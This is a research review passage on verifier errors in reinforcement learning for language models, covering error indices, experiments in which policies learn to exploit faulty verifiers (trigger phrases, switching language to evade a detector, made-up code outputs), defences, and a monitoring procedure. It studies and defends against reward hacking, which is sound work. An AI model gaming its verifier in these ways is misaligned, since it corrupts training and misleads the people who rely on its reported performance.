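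*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Its average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 when the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. These are averages of three runs, so the one-point gap between the two kinds of error is weak evidence at best.

Some policies tolerate far more noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But in the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive J is therefore a good sign but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

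### The same index for a soft reward

Let μ₁ be the verifier's average score for correct answers and μ₀ its average score for wrong ones. If the score depends on nothing else that matters to the policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid y] = \mu_0 + (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\,y$$

and subtracting the group's average removes μ₀. The graded counterpart of J is therefore

$$J_s = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

For a binary reward, μ₁ is 1 − m and μ₀ is f, which gives J again.

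Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a calibrated verifier scores half of the answers 0.7 and the other half 0.3. Of the correct answers, 70% score 0.7, so their average score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Wrong answers average 0.42, so J_s is 0.16. If the trainer applies a threshold at 0.5, the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, so J is 0.4.

With only two possible scores, the threshold stretches the distance between them from 0.4 to 1. This multiplies both the signal and the noise by 2.5, so the signal is no stronger relative to the noise. A trainer who compares J_s with J should therefore also compare how much the rewards vary among correct answers and among wrong ones.

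For any calibrated score, the index has a simple form:

$$J_s = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of correct answers. In the example, this is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. The numerator is the resolution from the decomposition of the Brier score, so a calibrated verifier that can't separate right from wrong has a J_s of zero.

If scores are miscalibrated, J_s has to be calculated directly, by subtracting the average reward for wrong answers from the average reward for correct ones. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, correct answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, so J_s was 0.32. Like AUROC, J_s is more informative when calculated within groups of answers to the same problem than when pooled over all problems.

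### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

The formula for J assumes that an answer's wording, format and method don't affect the verifier's errors. Real errors often depend on these features, which the policy can change. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic and study them by adding faults to a perfect verifier. For each fault, they trained two models for 500 steps to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then tested them on 500 new questions.

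| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
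| Accepts any answer that mentions Python | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

A delayed run learns more slowly but ends near the level of clean training, although OLMo's 80.0% fits this description only loosely. In a plateau, true accuracy rises but stops improving too early, and in a collapse it falls.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

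When a verifier consistently accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to produce more of them. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages disappeared and learning stopped.

The two word rules had such different results because the policy learned a whole style of answer along with the word. Answers with the opening word were otherwise normal, step-by-step solutions. Answers that mentioned Python contained code, which the model couldn't run, followed by a made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

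$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each answer would get from a perfect verifier. When the experiment was repeated with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to plateaus. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded as the policy learned to solve the problems.

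A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues accepted approximate answers only on one side of the right value, the initial false positive rate fell, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to give answers that were too high or too low. The effect of a fault also depends on what the policy tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never mentioned Python during training, so the verifier's Python-related fault had no effect on it.

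The damage also depends on how many problems the same mistake works on. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. By the end, this share averaged 2.5% when the accepted mistake differed from problem to problem, and 16% when it was the same for every problem. The 16% average depends heavily on one run that ended at 56%, and the median was only 11%. But true accuracy also differed, at 97% with different mistakes and 84% with the shared one.

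Li and colleagues attribute this to the problems sharing parameters. When the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, the policy becomes less likely to give that answer on other problems too. These rejections counteract a mistake that passes on only one problem, but there are none to counteract a mistake that passes on every problem. The effect disappeared when they gave each problem its own parameters. They also compared repairs that removed equal numbers of errors from the verifier, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points. A trainer with time to fix only some errors should start with wrong answers that the policy gives to many problems.

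### What a soft reward would change

Egashira and colleagues used only binary rewards, so we can only infer how a soft reward would affect these faults. Suppose a policy solves 20% of its problems and can also write a kind of wrong answer that the verifier scores 0.5. If the verifier is otherwise accurate, these answers get more than twice the policy's average reward of 0.2, so training reinforces them. Once the policy solves more than half of the problems, they get less than the average reward, and training discourages them. If the verifier scored them 1, they would never get less than the average.

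One experiment supports this. When the verifier had only a 50% chance of accepting an answer that mentioned Python, which gives the same average reward as always scoring it 0.5, the policy didn't exploit the fault and trained almost normally. When the chance was 80%, training was much slower but didn't collapse.

A soft reward should limit the damage when the verifier is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong, because a wrong answer scored 0.98 earns almost as much as a pass. A soft reward can also do more harm than a threshold. A wrong answer scored 0.4 earns 0.4 under a soft reward but nothing under a threshold of 0.5. If small changes raise a wrong answer's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3, a soft reward reinforces each change, while the threshold reinforces none of them.

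Graded scores have failed as rewards in practice. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. The reward came from a judge of the same size, which saw the reference answer and gave scores from 1 to 5. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, whereas a rule-based reward raised it to 72.9%. They did not test pass-or-fail verdicts from this judge, so a binary reward might have failed too.

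### How often verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many studies. Three sets of figures show how much verifiers for mathematics differ:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The first two rows come from the same test set, MATH-500. The reward model was tested on a different set, with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so the comparison with it is rough.

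At least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The share they accept also depends heavily on how the trainer sets them up. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

Tests for programs tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found only about half of these to be wrong. On tasks to repair real software, an automated attacker found, in 28.5% of cases, a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

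Language models used as verifiers also tend to accept too many wrong answers, with exceptions such as the reward model in the table. Policies can even get these verifiers to accept empty or formulaic answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten training runs collapsed, most of them for this reason.

Process reward models have a poor record as outcome rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a run by Agrawal, Liu and Huang in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. In another experiment, 43% of a policy's gain in reward came from wording, since it disappeared when the solutions were rephrased. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the problem by using the process reward model only for groups in which every answer had failed the outcome check.

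Nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of answers. *Variation in Verification* tested a verifier without reference answers on the work of increasingly strong models. As the models got stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The experiment involved no training, but a verifier may similarly catch a smaller share of wrong answers as a policy improves during training.

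### Partial defences

The usual defence against reward hacking is the KL penalty. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, answers with equal rewards keep their initial relative probabilities. With a binary reward, a wrong answer that passes therefore does not become more likely relative to a correct one that also passes. With a soft reward it can, because the wrong answer may score higher. If a wrong answer scores 0.95, a correct one scores 0.85 and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by e, or about 2.7.

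Real runs stop before they reach this optimum, and the shared parameters that Li and colleagues studied move the policy away from it. Rad and colleagues show that when a verifier's J is negative, a KL penalty limits how much the policy worsens but doesn't stop it from worsening.

Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. They argue that a verifier's mistakes often form narrow peaks of high reward, so a policy that stays where the reward is flat is less likely to exploit those mistakes. The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems with the judge that scored from 1 to 5.

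| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based reward, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage and added only about 0.1 seconds to a training step, compared with the 7.4 seconds spent writing answers. The policy still performed worse than the one trained with a rule-based reward. Without the penalty, the gradient grew as hacking began, so its size is a useful warning sign that needs no labels. But Ackermann and colleagues caution that a verifier may have broad, flat regions where its scores are wrong. The penalty could then steer the policy into one of these regions, and the size of the gradient would give no warning.

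In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict updates to directions taken from a clean training run. With this restriction, the model took longer to start exploiting shortcuts in mathematics.

Occasional use of a perfect verifier also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, training was delayed instead of stuck at a plateau. They had to use one at every second step to prevent the collapse, and even then, in most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

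### Why the training log is not enough

None of these methods identifies which accepted answers are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record can't either. Two training runs could have the same verifier, policy and random choices, with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the rewards, gradients and parameters would be identical, and any alarm based on them would go off equally often in both runs.

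By the same argument, no adjustment based only on this record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. Moya and colleagues include KL penalties and similar methods in this result. The proof allows for any pattern of errors. Warning signs such as a growing gradient can still be useful, but only because hacking often produces them. A trainer needs labels from outside the training loop to find out whether hacking is happening.

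### A monitoring procedure

The trainer first needs a trusted check, such as an answer key, a thorough set of tests, an expert or a much stronger judge. If an answer key exists, the trainer can check every trace against it without counting the result in the reward, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did. Otherwise, the trainer can label about 200 traces roughly every 25 steps, and these must come from the current policy. It is best to label whole groups of traces for the same problem, because single traces can't show how well the verifier ranks answers within a group.

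The simplest quantity to track is the average reward minus the true accuracy, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls the reward–correctness gap. If the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.20, and most of the increase in reward does not reflect better accuracy. With 200 labeled traces, the standard error of the gap is about 0.02 if the scores are as accurate as those of Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision head. It is somewhat larger if many traces answer the same problems.

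The gap can miss errors that cancel out. If half of all answers are correct and the verifier misjudges 10% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero. At 30%, the gap is still zero, but J falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The trainer should also track the share of wrong answers that score highly, and how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one in the same group. ECE is useful too, but 200 traces are too few to measure it well, so it makes sense to pool the latest thousand or so.

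Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the best example of such monitoring. They checked all 25,600 answers from each 100-step run against the answer key:

| Measure | Decision head | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Only correct answer in a group ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

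Both judges scored answers too low on average. The gap between the decision head's scores and the actual accuracy hardly changed during training, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the head's errors. Most of the head's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 came from this steady underestimate, which does little harm in GRPO. The correction to the head's scores was based on other models' answers, but the head's calibration carried over fairly well to a new and changing policy.

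Each judge scored answers from the policy it was training, so the two sets of answers differ, which weakens the comparison. The figures also cover only the runs on the full set of mathematics problems. In the run on hard problems, a few hundred labels would have revealed the head's overconfidence early.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical questions with a weak judge that checked answers against lists of criteria, and used a panel of stronger models as the trusted check. At first, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that the policy had newly gained credit for, and by the end this share had risen by about 25 percentage points. The policy's quality peaked at step 200 and then declined, which a trainer could not have noticed from the weak judge's reward alone. A policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end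 of its run.

No study has established when a trainer should step in. The limits below are reasonable starting values, and a few hundred labels are usually enough to tell whether one has been crossed, except for ECE, which needs the larger pool.

| Quantity | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward minus true accuracy | Moves by more than 0.05 from its starting value | Refit the scores on recent labels |
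| ECE on pooled recent traces | Doubles | Refit the scores |
| Correct answers outscoring wrong ones, within groups | Falls by 10 percentage points | Retrain or replace the verifier |
| Wrong answers scoring above 0.5 | Share doubles | Read them, and pause if they have something in common |
| Length, or share of traces cut off | Changes by more than a quarter | Read a sample of traces |
| True accuracy | Falls at two checks in a row while the reward rises | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |

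Once a policy has found wrong answers that the verifier scores higher than correct ones, refitting won't stop it from producing them. Increasing answer length is the least reliable sign of this problem, since answers can also grow longer when the reward comes from an answer key. A policy that judges its own answers needs more frequent checks, because its grading can become more lenient as it trains.

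### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what researchers should publish about a verifier, since many papers leave out the details needed to interpret their results. It includes:

- the verifier's version and settings, and separately those of whatever grades the final test
- false positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training
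- true accuracy alongside the training reward, for both the final and the best checkpoint
- results from several runs, more than one family of models, and a control with random rewards
- tests on problems published after the model's training data

The survey also advises against treating varied outputs from a policy as a sign that training is going well. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to other models.

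Researchers who use a soft reward should publish J_s as well as J. They should also publish the spread of scores among correct and wrong answers, the correction they applied to the raw scores, and which answers they fitted it on. Agnihotri and Kapoor's paper meets much of this standard. It includes a random-reward control, measurements on the policy's own answers, and the constants of its correction, but it falls short on repeated runs and on testing more than one policy.
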